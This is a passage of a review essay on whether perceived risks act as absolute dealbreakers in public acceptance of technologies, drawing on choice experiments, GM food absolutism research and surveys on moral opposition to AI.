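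The vaccine study estimated ω at −0.21. At that value, the fitted equation implies that once price is a vaccine's best attribute, cutting it further makes no difference. Effectiveness would lose its influence as the best attribute only if ω reached −0.38. These figures are rounded averages, and the true effect of further price cuts may not be exactly zero, but they suggest that a lesser benefit can lose its influence well before a greater one does.

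Judgements of people's morals come closer to a veto. In experiments from the early 1970s that Birnbaum reviews, people rated the morals of someone who had done one terrible thing, such as killing their mother without justification, and several good deeds. More good deeds raised the rating, but only up to a ceiling at which people still called the person immoral. Birnbaum and Stegner found a similar ceiling in the study of used cars. When an inspector with very little expertise valued a car at $300 and another valued it at $650, the average buyer's price never rose above $550, even if the second inspector was highly expert.

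A ceiling of this kind would amount to a veto if it were lower than the point at which someone accepts a technology.

People also discount the good features of things that are inconvenient rather than risky. In 1977 Norman asked 24 college students how likely they would be to use imaginary bus services that differed in fare, walking distance, number of stops and hours of service. When one feature was bad, the others mattered less. He described the answers with a geometric average, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a bus service that scores zero on any feature scores zero overall.

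Singh, Palaniswamy and Pradhan (1980), in *An Information Integration Theory Analysis of Attractiveness of Bus Systems*, asked bus riders how much they would like to travel on services that differed in frequency, fare and comfort. Like the students, the riders combined the attributes by multiplying. Rescaling could remove this interaction too, so the bus studies alone cannot rule out an effect of the rating scale. They do suggest that when risk weakens the effect of benefit, the reason need not be a special fear of danger, since a long walk to the bus stop can weaken the effect of a service's other attributes in the same way.

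### Several risks at once

Most technologies carry more than one risk, and people have to combine the risks before weighing them against any benefit. Adding a second risk should make a product seem more dangerous, but if people average the risks, a small second risk could make it seem safer.

Mourali and Yang (2023), in *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making*, found this paradox in eight studies with 5,152 participants. Their slides for a talk on the work, *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, describe one of the comparisons. Some people read about a medicine with a 30 per cent chance of abdominal cramps, and others read about one that also had a 1 per cent chance of blurred vision. People judge the second kind of medicine less risky, even though it has an additional risk.

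Mourali and Yang think people make this mistake because they sort the probabilities into categories such as "high risk" and "low risk" and then average the categories. Adding the minor side effect also made people say they were more willing to take the medicine. In the University of Calgary's *Haskayne researcher finds better ways to communicate a medication's risks* (2022), Mourali adds that being comfortable with numbers did not seem to protect people from the mistake. A bar chart that stacked the small risk on top of the large one did protect them.

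An earlier study of a hypothetical preventive treatment also suggests that people do not add up side effects. In *Explanations for Side Effect Aversion in Preventive Medical Treatment Decisions* (2009), the presence of a side effect made people less willing to have the treatment, but the number made no difference.

Mourali and Yang's most relevant prediction for dealbreakers is that averaging will fail once people see one side effect as too risky. To test it, they described a medicine to 1,551 people. Its first side effect had a probability of either 45 or 75 per cent, and its second was either absent or had one of six probabilities between 1 and 35 per cent. They report that the paradox disappeared when one side effect was extremely likely.

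Ordinary averaging does not predict this result, because adding a mild side effect should improve the average more when the first side effect is worse. Giving the worst side effect a fixed amount of extra weight would make the improvement smaller, but the improvement would still grow as the first side effect got worse. The result makes more sense if people judge the medicine by its worst side effect alone once that side effect is bad enough, as in the minimum model.

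That would be a kind of cut-off, but it applies to how people combine risks. A person may stop letting a minor side effect make a major one seem less serious, and still take the medicine if it would save her life. Mourali and Yang varied the side effects but not the benefits, so their experiments don't show whether a more effective medicine would have persuaded the people who faced the highest risk.

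## Choice experiments and the people who will not trade

Economists usually study trade-offs by asking people to choose between options instead of rating them. In a discrete choice experiment, each person makes a series of choices between described products, and analysts infer from those choices how much of one attribute makes up for a given amount of another. Medical researchers use the method to estimate how much risk patients would accept in exchange for a more effective treatment. Some participants seem to ignore the benefits, and for them a risk may be a dealbreaker.

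### Building a choice experiment

Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, surveyed 176 American patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. CAR-T therapy, which re-engineers a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer, may hold the disease off for years without further drugs. But it can cause severe complications in the first few months, and a few patients die. The usual alternative is maintenance therapy, which is safer at the start but has continuing side effects such as fatigue.

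The researchers began by choosing the attributes and their levels.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Time until the cancer returns | 3, 5 or 10 years |
| Limits on daily activities | None, minor or moderate |
| Chance of a 10-day hospital stay for severe complications | 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% |
| Chance that the treatment causes death within three months | 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% |

They combined these levels into imaginary treatments and arranged them in 144 pairs. Each patient saw eight pairs, labelled only "Treatment A" and "Treatment B", and picked the one that would be better for a friend much like themselves. The two highest risks of death were worse than those of any real early treatment, so that the survey could find the point at which patients stopped accepting more risk.

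A single choice reveals little. If a patient prefers ten years with a 5 per cent risk of death to three years with no risk, we know only that seven more years are worth at least that much risk to her. Choices between other pairs narrow the range. Analysts then give each level a weight, add up the weights to get each treatment's value, V, and look for the weights that best predict the choices. In the standard logit model, the probability of choosing A is

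P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]

If the two values are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A is one point better and 88 per cent if A is two points better.

Sutphin and colleagues allowed the value of extra years to depend on how limited the patient's activities were, but not on the risk of death, so their equation could not show whether a high risk of death makes extra years less appealing.

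### How much risk a benefit buys

The maximum acceptable risk is the largest increase in risk that people would accept for a given benefit. We can calculate it for the 65 per cent of patients whom Sutphin and colleagues classed as willing to trade. With minor limits on activities, three years until relapse has a weight of −1.46 and five years has a weight of +0.40, so two extra years are worth 1.86 points. The weights for the risk of death are +0.88 at 0 per cent, −0.06 at 5 per cent and −1.45 at 10 per cent.

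Raising the risk of death from zero to 5 per cent subtracts 0.94 points from the benefit, leaving 0.92. Between 5 and 10 per cent, each further percentage point of risk subtracts about 0.28, so the remaining benefit can offset another 3.3 percentage points. The maximum acceptable risk of death is therefore about 8.3 per cent if nothing else changes. Sutphin and colleagues report 8.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.1 to 9.9. Seven extra years add 3.35 points, more than the 2.33 subtracted by the highest risk in the survey, 10 per cent, so no risk of death in the survey was high enough to cancel that benefit for the average trader.

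How much risk people will accept depends heavily on the harm. In *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, patients would accept an additional 2.0 per cent risk of serious infection to raise their chance of remission from 20 to 40 per cent, but only an additional 0.7 per cent risk of cancer. It also differs between people. *Guidance or Misdirection?* (2026) sorted people into three groups by their choices about a heart device. The table shows what each group would accept for a year of life with mild symptoms, calculated from the published weights.

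| Group | Maximum risk of death within 30 days for one extra year | Extra years needed to offset a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Pro-device" | 13% | 0.9 |
| "Pro-device, risk-sensitive" | 3% | 4.2 |
| "Anti-device" | 1.4% | 3.5 |

The last column gives a number of extra years that would offset the device even for the "anti-device" group, but this does not show that everyone in the group would accept the trade. An additive equation gives a finite number whenever the benefit has a positive weight, even if some people in the group would refuse however many years they were offered. The calculation also assumes that the fourth extra year is worth as much as the first. When the extra years come with more severe symptoms, the group's weight for them was not reliably different from zero, so there is no good evidence that such years would persuade them at all.

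A risk can also be the most important attribute in a study without being a veto. In *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, avoiding serious infection mattered more than any single benefit of a new way to attach an artificial leg. Limiting daily pain was 0.70 times as important, and eliminating problems with the socket was 0.40 times as important. Added together, the two benefits slightly outweigh the infection risk (1.10 to 1).

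*Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* points out that trade-off rates have no meaning for someone who never trades. The same is true of a maximum acceptable risk, so Sutphin and colleagues calculated theirs only for the traders. Their figure of 8 per cent can easily be quoted as the risk patients will accept, but it leaves out the people most likely to have a dealbreaker.

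### Counting non-traders

In studies of risk, a non-trader is someone who always picks the option with the lowest risk. The number of non-traders in the myeloma survey depends on how strictly we apply that definition. Only 10 of the 176 patients (6 per cent) chose the treatment with the lower risk of death in all eight pairs, but about half did so in at least six.

Sutphin and colleagues estimated that 28 per cent of patients cared only about the risk of death. They fitted a model with three groups: one that traded, one that chose at random, and one whose weights they fixed at zero for everything except the risk of death. The 28 per cent are the patients who best fitted the third group. In an earlier version with two groups and no fixed weights, 53 per cent of patients belonged to a group in which only the risk of death had a reliable effect.

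The 28 per cent can exceed the 6 per cent because the model allows for mistakes and indifference. According to the group's weights, a member would choose a treatment with no risk of death over one with a 1 per cent risk only 63 per cent of the time, but over one with a 10 per cent risk 99 per cent of the time. These patients may therefore have cared little about small risks but let large ones decide their choice.

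Always picking the safer treatment doesn't show that a patient has a dealbreaker. The survey asked her only which of two treatments was better. If one had a 5 per cent risk of death and the other 10 per cent, she would pick the first, although she might refuse both if she could. Her answers fit a lexicographic rule with risk first, but they don't show whether she has a cut-off or where it lies.

A "neither" option helps with this. Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz (2010), in *The Influence of Attribute Cutoffs on Consumers' Choices of a Functional Food*, included one when they asked 1,009 Canadians to choose between bottles of canola oil. The oils differed in price, country of origin, omega-3 content and whether the label said they were genetically modified (GM). Before choosing, 39 per cent said they were unwilling to buy any food with GM ingredients.

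The share of choices that go to an option is less informative than the share of people who always choose it. In an experiment on automated vehicles in six European countries, participants chose conventional cars 70 per cent of the time. This could mean that 70 per cent of people would never use an automated vehicle, or that everyone would use one for three trips in ten.

### Why someone might never trade

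Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, give three explanations for people who always choose the same alternative, which apply equally well to people who always choose the safest. Such people may have a preference so strong that nothing in the survey could outweigh it. They may be bored, tired or confused, and have found a quick way to finish. Or they may be making a political point, like a driver who opposes road tolls and rejects every toll road, however much time it saves, in the hope of influencing policy.

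People who refuse every trade-off in a survey may have a strong preference and still be willing to accept a larger benefit than the survey offered. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, found evidence of this in three Norwegian surveys of travellers. The surveys typically varied each feature of a trip by 25 per cent either way, so someone with a 40-minute commute would see times between 30 and 50 minutes. A traveller who values time highly might always choose the faster trip because no discount offered was worth the delay.

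Travellers were more likely to choose on travel time alone if they had higher incomes or longer journeys. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if they were only saving effort. Those who chose on one attribute were also more likely to have said beforehand that the difference between its highest and lowest levels was very important. Killi and colleagues concluded that most of them had strong preferences and had seen too narrow a range of options, although some may have been simplifying the task.

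The obvious way to get people to trade is to offer them more. When researchers asked 203 university students to choose between future states of health and then asked follow-up questions, only one student still refused to trade. But the students were trading the timing of ill health against its duration, which may be easier than trading against a risk of death. Hess and colleagues also warn that very large offers make the survey less realistic.

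Shortcuts are harder to rule out. In the myeloma survey, older patients without a college degree were more likely to choose on the risk of death alone. Sutphin and colleagues suggest that older patients may have had less to gain from extra years, or that less educated patients may have simplified a difficult task. Their data-quality checks would not settle whether patients were simplifying. One check flagged patients who chose a treatment that was worse in every respect, but a patient who looks only at the risk of death would pass, because the worse treatment also has the higher risk of death.

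Hess and colleagues conclude that researchers generally can't distinguish these explanations from the choices alone, so they have to ask participants how they decided. Researchers could also adapt the threshold technique. In *Different diseases, different needs* (2024), researchers offered people a gene therapy with greater benefits than their current treatment, then varied its risk until they switched. Keeping the risk high and raising the benefit until the person accepts would come close to the strict test for a veto. Someone who was only saving effort might start to pay attention as the offers improved, and someone who still refused at the largest benefit could explain why.

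### Hard cut-offs and penalties

Economists have two main ways to build a cut-off into a model of choice. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, use a hard cut-off. In their model, people first screen the options, and any option that fails has no chance of being chosen. People then choose among the remaining options as they would in an ordinary choice model. Gilbride and Allenby inferred the screening rules from people's choices, without asking about them. In a study of camera choices, they estimated that 92 per cent of participants screened on at least one attribute.

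Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, instead assumes that people can break their own limits, with a penalty for doing so. This is the soft cut-off described earlier, and it becomes a hard cut-off as the penalty grows towards infinity. In Swait's data, soft cut-offs predicted choices better than a model with a separate screening stage.

Ding and colleagues applied Swait's approach to canola oil, basing each participant's cut-offs on what they had said before the experiment. Each participant made six choices, so we can use the published counts to estimate how often people violated each kind of cut-off.

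| Stated limit | People who stated it | Choices that broke it | Share of those people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GM food | 393 | 99 | 4% |
| No fortified food | 84 | 56 | 11% |
| Only Canadian oil | 336 | 311 | 15% |
| At most $4.99 a litre | About 393 | 555 | 24% |
| At most $2.49 a litre | About 117 | 399 | 57% |

Participants could always have kept to their limits by choosing "no purchase", so each of these choices was a real exception. People with the lowest price limit broke it more often than they kept it, perhaps because few of the oils were that cheap. People with a limit on GM food kept to it far more often. They broke it 99 times in total, so at least 294 of the 393, or 29 per cent of the whole sample, never did. Ding and colleagues report that Green and colleagues also found people less likely to break a stated cut-off on an important attribute.

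Without cut-offs, an ordinary additive model estimated that a GM label lowered an oil's value by 0.83 points for everyone. When cut-offs were added, the estimated reduction was 0.28 points for people who had not ruled out GM food and 2.21 for those who had. The label therefore reduced the odds of choosing an oil by about a quarter in the first group and about nine tenths in the second. The single estimate of 0.83 describes neither group well, and the model with cut-offs fitted the choices significantly better.

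Someone who refuses GM oil in all six choices may still have a small chance of accepting it, so these refusals don't establish that at least 29 per cent of Canadians have a strict veto on GM food. If all 393 people had a soft cut-off and a 4 per cent chance of picking a GM oil in each choice, about 78 per cent of them would still get through six choices without picking one. *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis* (Rouwendal and Blaeij, 2004) makes the general point that the ordinary logit model can produce choices that look lexicographic.

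The benefits were also modest, at most extra omega-3 and a lower price, and participants could often get the same from the other bottle. They might have answered differently about a GM crop that prevented a serious disease. Stated limits may not be fixed, either. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust them as they learn more about the options. They also found some signs that the same unmeasured influences shaped both the limits and the choices.

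### Choosing, screening and rating

The task affects how willing people are to trade. Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, reviews experiments on how people change their strategy to suit the task. People tended to weigh advantages against disadvantages when they had two options, but began to eliminate options that failed on some attribute when they had many. In Payne's own 1976 experiment, 17 of the 18 participants made this switch, as did 14 of 25 in a later one. Adding more attributes instead of more options did not have the same effect.

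The likely reason is that eliminating options saves effort when the list is long, as it did for the car shoppers. The myeloma survey presented two treatments at a time, which should have encouraged trading, so its share of apparent non-traders is more notable.

Whether people rate or choose also affects how they search for information. Billings and Scherer, who found the strong differences between judging and choosing mentioned earlier, gave 104 students information about eight candidates for residence hall adviser. Some students chose the best candidate, and others judged how well each would do. The researchers expected the choosers to look at less information and to compare candidates on one attribute at a time, as people do when they eliminate options. The task made more difference than telling students that the decision was important. Marcy (1990), in *Accountability of the Decision Maker*,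 likewise found that rating tasks led people to search for information in ways typical of compensatory judgement.

The task can even reverse people's preferences. In experiments that Payne describes, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but were willing to pay more for the one with the larger prize. The result held up in a Las Vegas casino and when economists tried to discredit it. One explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and "it's safer" is a good one, while naming a price draws their attention to the prize. Other research suggests that ratings fall between choices and prices, so the gap between rating and choosing may be smaller than this example implies.

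Surveys in which people rate technologies may therefore understate how many would veto them. A person who scores an AI judge for risk and usefulness before rating it overall has just been prompted to consider both. But none of the experiments on ratings and choices compared the two tasks for risky technologies, so the size of any understatement is unknown.

Choosing from many options can also make vetoes look more common than they are. A manager who strikes the most dangerous robots off a list of 20 loses little, because many safer ones remain. If a dangerous robot were the only one that could do the job, the same manager might weigh its benefits and buy it. A researcher looking for vetoes therefore needs to ask about each technology separately.

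## People who say no benefit would change their mind

Some researchers ask people directly whether any benefit would change their mind about a particular technology. They take their questions from research on protected values, which the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described in 1997. A protected value is one that someone says must not be traded for any amount of other goods. For example, many people think selling human organs is wrong and should be illegal, even if an organ market would leave people better off on average.

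People with a protected value typically say that consequences don't matter, which psychologists call consequence insensitivity. They often add that allowing a little of what they object to is as bad as allowing a lot (quantity insensitivity), and that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it (universalism). Of these three attitudes, consequence insensitivity is the closest to a dealbreaker.

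The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied taboo trade-offs, in which people find the comparison itself offensive. If an employer asked workers how much money would make up for a lost hand, some would be angry before anyone named a figure. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian opinion on gene editing in farming, explains that people may refuse to choose at all when faced with such a question. In a choice experiment that forces an answer, researchers could easily mistake them for respondents who ignore trade-offs because they are bored or confused.

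### Opposition to GM food

Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted Baron and Spranca's questions for an online survey of Americans. They recruited 1,022 people to match the population in age, gender and income, and kept the 859 who passed two attention checks. Participants said whether they opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals, and whether they thought it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

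After excluding 56 people who said they did not oppose genetic engineering but would prohibit it anyway, the researchers had usable pairs of answers from 803 people. Of these, 515 (64 per cent) opposed genetic engineering, and 366 of the opponents would prohibit it whatever the risks and benefits. Scott et al. call these 366 people "absolutist" opponents, who make up 71 per cent of the opponents and 46 per cent of the 803.

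Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, found even higher shares of absolutists among opponents in a sample of 1,599 people from three countries. The shares were 81 per cent in the United States, 87 per cent in Germany and 93 per cent in France. The table compares the 2013 survey with a conference presentation by Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, which apparently used the same three-country data.

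| Sample | Not opposed | Opposed, but not absolutely | Absolutely opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2013 | 36% | 19% | 46% |
| United States, later survey | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

Taken at face value, these answers mean that roughly half of Americans and most Germans and French people would reject GM food whatever its benefits. In the canola oil experiment, at least 29 per cent of the Canadian participants never chose a GM oil. The countries and questions differ, and it is also easier to say that nothing would change your mind than to turn down a better product repeatedly.

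### Disgust, fear and perceived harm

Scott et al. suggest that many absolutists object to GM food because it disgusts them. Their participants read about people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. When the researchers considered anger and disgust together, only disgust distinguished the absolutists from the other opponents.

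Protected values do not always involve disgust in this way. The same participants also judged a fishing method that kills dolphins, and 72 per cent of those who gave consistent answers opposed it absolutely. Anger, but not disgust, distinguished these absolutists from other opponents.

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, objected that people call almost anything they dislike "disgusting", and that Scott et al. had not measured fear. They asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania to imagine seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or shaking a sweaty hand. The students took three surveys, three weeks apart. In one of the first two, they rated how disgusting each event was, and in the other, how much it made them gag, feel "creeped out" and so on. In the third, they gave their views on GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research.

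Students who rated the events as more disgusting were more opposed to GM food (a correlation of 0.25), as in the earlier result. But nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, which psychologists regard as the core of disgust, were almost unrelated to opposition (0.03). Opposition was more closely related to feeling creeped out (0.25), a phrase the students associated with unease about a possible threat. Royzman and colleagues concluded that fear of uncertain danger explained opposition better than disgust did. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, though, so neither emotion explains most of the differences between students.

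The dispute matters because a person who opposes GM food out of fear might accept it if she came to believe it was safe, whereas a person who opposes it out of disgust might not. The two teams still disagreed in 2018, when one reported that GM food evokes more disgust than fear and the other reported that it mostly evokes worry and suspicion.

In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein denied that the survey by Scott et al. had found any absolutism. They calculated that among the supposed absolutists, perceived harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in moral judgements as disgust did. This measure makes differences look large because it roughly squares the ratio between predictors' weights, so a predictor with only about five and a half times the weight of another accounts for 30 times as much variation. Scott et al. replied that both the figure and the broader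 claim were false.

Perceived risk nevertheless mattered a great deal in Scott et al.'s results. The researchers asked all participants how strongly they supported five legal restrictions on GM food, including a complete ban on sales. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with 0.55 standard deviations more support for restrictions, compared with 0.12 for disgust. Perceived benefit made no reliable difference after controlling for perceived risk, disgust and trust.

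Brauner's surveys found nearly the opposite, with benefit usually having the larger weight. Those surveys asked how positive people felt about a technology, while this one asked whether the law should restrict it. People may consider a technology's usefulness when they say how much they like it, but not when they decide whether to allow it. The studies also covered different technologies, so we can't be sure that the different questions explain the different results. The equation doesn't show that perceived risk acts as a veto either, because it estimates only the average effect of benefit, not its effect among people who see high risk.

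A strong link between perceived risk and support for a ban does not show that absolutists would accept a safe GM food, because someone who objects on principle may also come to see the food as dangerous. People in the experiments on the affect heuristic similarly let one judgement influence another.

### Do people mean it?

A German survey gives good reason to doubt that everyone who agrees with an absolute statement means it literally. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, asked 636 people for their views on GM plants as food. They gave the 484 opponents three absolute statements based on Baron and Spranca's questions, and the opponents agreed with 2.29 on average. Even the 203 mildest opponents, who said only that they tended towards opposing GM plants, agreed with 1.97 on average, though such mild opposition is hard to reconcile with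 wanting a ban whatever the consequences.

The 152 supporters saw three statements that mirrored the opponents' and agreed with an average of 1.42 of them. One was that GM plants should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. The average doesn't show how many agreed with that one, but surely few supporters would really allow a crop that poisoned everyone who ate it. Many people probably use absolute statements to express a strong opinion. The opponents also weren't generally averse to weighing consequences, since two thirds of them approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it would kill one worker instead of five.

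The wording can make absolutism even easier to endorse. Royzman and colleagues asked students whether there should be "restrictions" on each technology regardless of its benefits and risks, whereas Scott et al. had asked about prohibition. Someone who wants safety inspectors at nuclear power stations could strongly agree with restrictions and still welcome a new station nearby. The fear that Royzman and colleagues linked to these answers may therefore explain a desire for regulation better than it explains rejection of the technology.

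Royzman's group tested the original wording in five further studies, published in 2019 as *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*. They found that most apparent absolutists did not understand the key question or could not give a valid answer to it. When they clarified the question and screened out people who could not validly answer it, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world where GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

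This seriously challenges the figures in the table, although the screening may have removed some people with firm objections along with those who were confused. A woman so convinced of the dangers that she can't imagine a safe GM tomato can't properly answer a question about one, but she might still refuse every GM tomato she is actually offered.

Baron had doubts about how seriously to take people who say no benefit would change their mind. In 2000 he and Leshner found that people often set such absolute positions aside when the probability or amount of harm was small enough. Royzman and colleagues cite this work to suggest that these positions are unreflective generalisations, which people may revise when they meet a strong counterexample. For example, someone who would ban all genetic engineering of animals might make an exception for a goat whose milk contained a drug her child needed.

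A person who makes exceptions for small harms may still have a dealbreaker. Suppose she would accept a one-in-a-billion chance that a new crop wipes out a species, but would reject a one-in-a-hundred chance however large the harvest. She has a cut-off somewhere between those two risks, even though she does not give the species infinite weight, which would make even the smaller risk unacceptable.

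Arguments about benefits had little visible effect in a pilot study by Scott et al. They showed 355 online workers ten arguments for GM food, two of which described large benefits for the world's poor, such as preventing blindness caused by a lack of vitamin A. Of those who read the arguments before answering the questions, 29 per cent were absolutists, compared with 35 per cent of those who answered first. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the groups were about equal in size, the data are compatible with anything from a rise in absolutism of about 4 percentage points to a fall of about 16. Opponents rated even the best arguments as unpersuasive. They may have doubted that the benefits were real, in which case the study did not test whether believing in them would change their minds.

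Absolutists may respond better to arguments that aren't about benefits. The 2019 conference talk reported that opposition to GM food responded specifically to arguments that addressed moral objections. If so, people who correctly say that no benefit would change their minds can still change them for other reasons.

Opponents' behaviour is another test of what they say. Scott et al. point out that many packaged foods in the United States contain GM corn or soybeans, so many opponents probably eat GM food regularly. But they may not know they are eating it, in which case their behaviour doesn't show that they are willing to.

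### Moral opposition to AI

Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues applied the same questions to AI in a working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They began with American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found levels of moral language about AI comparable to those for GM organisms and vaccines. A summary reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* gives the number of headlines as 69,890. Headlines show how journalists write about a technology, so they are at best indirect evidence of whether readers would refuse to use it.

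The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. The share who opposed a use outright ranged from 6 to 44 per cent, and most opponents' answers indicated consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism. If just over half the opponents of each use were absolutists, absolutists would make up about 3 per cent of Americans for the least opposed use and 22 per cent for the most opposed. Even the higher figure is less than half the share who said they would ban genetic engineering whatever the consequences.

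An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses of AI. Most opponents of AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this was not true of the fourth use.

People who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others too, and a single underlying attitude best described their answers. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this as evidence of a general moral sentiment about AI instead of separate judgements about the risks and benefits of each use. The dangers of AI art and AI legal advice are probably too different to explain the pattern, but a general fear of AI or a habit of agreeing with strongly worded statements could also produce it. Royzman and colleagues found a similar pattern across GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research, which have little in common except that they are technologies that worry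 people.

Opponents who moralised AI typically gave practical reasons for their views. They may have started with a moral objection and then looked for respectable arguments to support it. Alternatively, they may have been worried about practical harms all along and exaggerated when they said consequences would make no difference. Asking them to imagine AI without those harms, as Royzman's group did with GM food, would help distinguish these explanations.

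The final study has the advantage of measuring behaviour. The researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days for a task in which using AI would benefit them. Another version of the abstract for *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* says the task was grading. Each additional standard deviation of moralisation in the earlier survey went with a 42 per cent decrease in AI use. The long delay makes it unlikely that participants were simply trying to be consistent with their earlier answers.

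A 42 per cent decrease in use is large, but it falls short of refusal. If a person with an average moralisation score uses AI ten times, and the same proportional decrease applies throughout, someone one standard deviation above average would use it 5.8 times. Someone two standard deviations above, who moralises AI more than about 98 per cent of people if scores follow a bell curve, would still use it 3.4 times.

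Some people might still have vetoed the AI, since average use would also fall by 42 per cent if 42 per cent of people with a high score never used it and the rest used it as much as anyone else. The number of absolutists who never used it, especially as the reward for using it grew, would be more informative than the average.

Whether it is reasonable to refuse AI absolutely is a separate question, which Oldemburgo de Mello has addressed in two essays. *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, from June 2026, argued that critics were withdrawing from discussions that needed them. Her former supervisor Michael Inzlicht, who published the essay, complained that people sometimes refuse to examine their strong opinions about AI. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) then considered the reply that absolute refusal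 is a perfectly reasonable moral position. By Inzlicht's account, she accepts that it could be, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and how people come to moralise things.

Jauernig and colleagues share the concern about debate, since facts about what a technology does can't persuade someone who thinks they are irrelevant. They also describe the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's argument for principled refusal. She is sceptical of self-driving cars because they might have to choose whom to harm, and she thinks machines should not make such decisions, even if the cars make roads safer. This is a considered position that people can argue for or against, though accident statistics wouldn't settle it. Giving some values absolute priority raises further philosophical problems, but refusing to trade those values off against benefits doesn't by itself show that someone has stopped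 thinking.

### Refusing the risk or refusing the technology

Even if every absolutist meant what they said, these surveys would not show that risk was their reason for refusing. The factory worker who rejects a robot as too dangerous would accept a safe one, but the man who rejects AI judges on principle would refuse even a faultless one. Both judgements are non-compensatory, but only the factory worker's is based on risk.

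The table shows how people with different reasons for opposing a technology would respond to three offers, each with a benefit as large as they could want.

| Reason for opposing the technology now | Same risk as now | Minor risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits are too small for the risk | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The present risk is a dealbreaker | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Any risk at all is a dealbreaker | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
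| The technology is wrong in itself | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The standard question is whether people would prohibit the technology however great its benefits and however minor its risks, which corresponds to the middle column. Someone like the factory worker should disagree, because she would accept the technology if the risk were minor. Researchers would count her as a non-absolutist, along with people who weigh risk against benefit. The absolutists would include people who object to the technology in itself and people who won't tolerate even a tiny chance of a harm such as an ecological disaster. The usual measure of absolute opposition therefore misses many people for whom a risk is a dealbreaker, and groups others with people who don't object to the risk at all.

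The experiment in which opponents imagined safe and useful GM food corresponds to the last column. The majority who welcomed it can't have thought GM food was wrong in itself, but its risk may still have been a dealbreaker for them. Because the researchers changed risk and benefit together, we can't tell whether greater benefits alone would have persuaded them. Gray and Schein may be right that opponents care about harm, but some opponents may still refuse to accept that harm for any benefit.

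People also object to technologies for reasons that have little to do with danger. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI, from having a romantic relationship with a robot to letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each person rated how acceptable 12 of them were and ticked whether each one was risky, benefited someone, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. Together, these five descriptions predicted average acceptability very accurately.

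If a survey asks only about risk and benefit, people who object to a technology because they find it dishonest or unnatural may express their disapproval by calling it risky. If they also say no benefit would change their minds, a researcher could easily conclude that they rejected the technology because of its risk, but making it safer would not win them over.

An objection of principle is hard to isolate, as research on autonomous weapons shows. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, uses three statements to measure principled opposition to weapons that kill without human control. One is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The study distinguishes this opposition from doubts about civilian deaths, effectiveness or escalation, and acknowledges that measuring those doubts would require questions that vary the expected results.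 But someone who expects the weapons to kill civilians by mistake might agree with all three statements for that reason.

A researcher could ask opponents two further questions to find out whether they object to the risk itself. The first is whether they would accept the weapons if the danger to civilians were as great as they now expect but the weapons would end a war much sooner. The second is whether they would accept weapons that never harmed a civilian. People who said no to the first and yes to the second would be refusing the risk, while people who said no to both would have some other objection.

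## What people do when real benefits are offered

When governments look for a place to bury nuclear waste, they or their research advisers often ask residents whether money would make up for the danger. This question comes close to the strict test for a veto because the benefit grows while the danger stays the same. An offer of $5,000 a year is also easier to think about than "any benefit, however great". But the sums in the best-known studies were hypothetical, so residents gave up no real money by refusing them.

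### A Swiss village before a referendum

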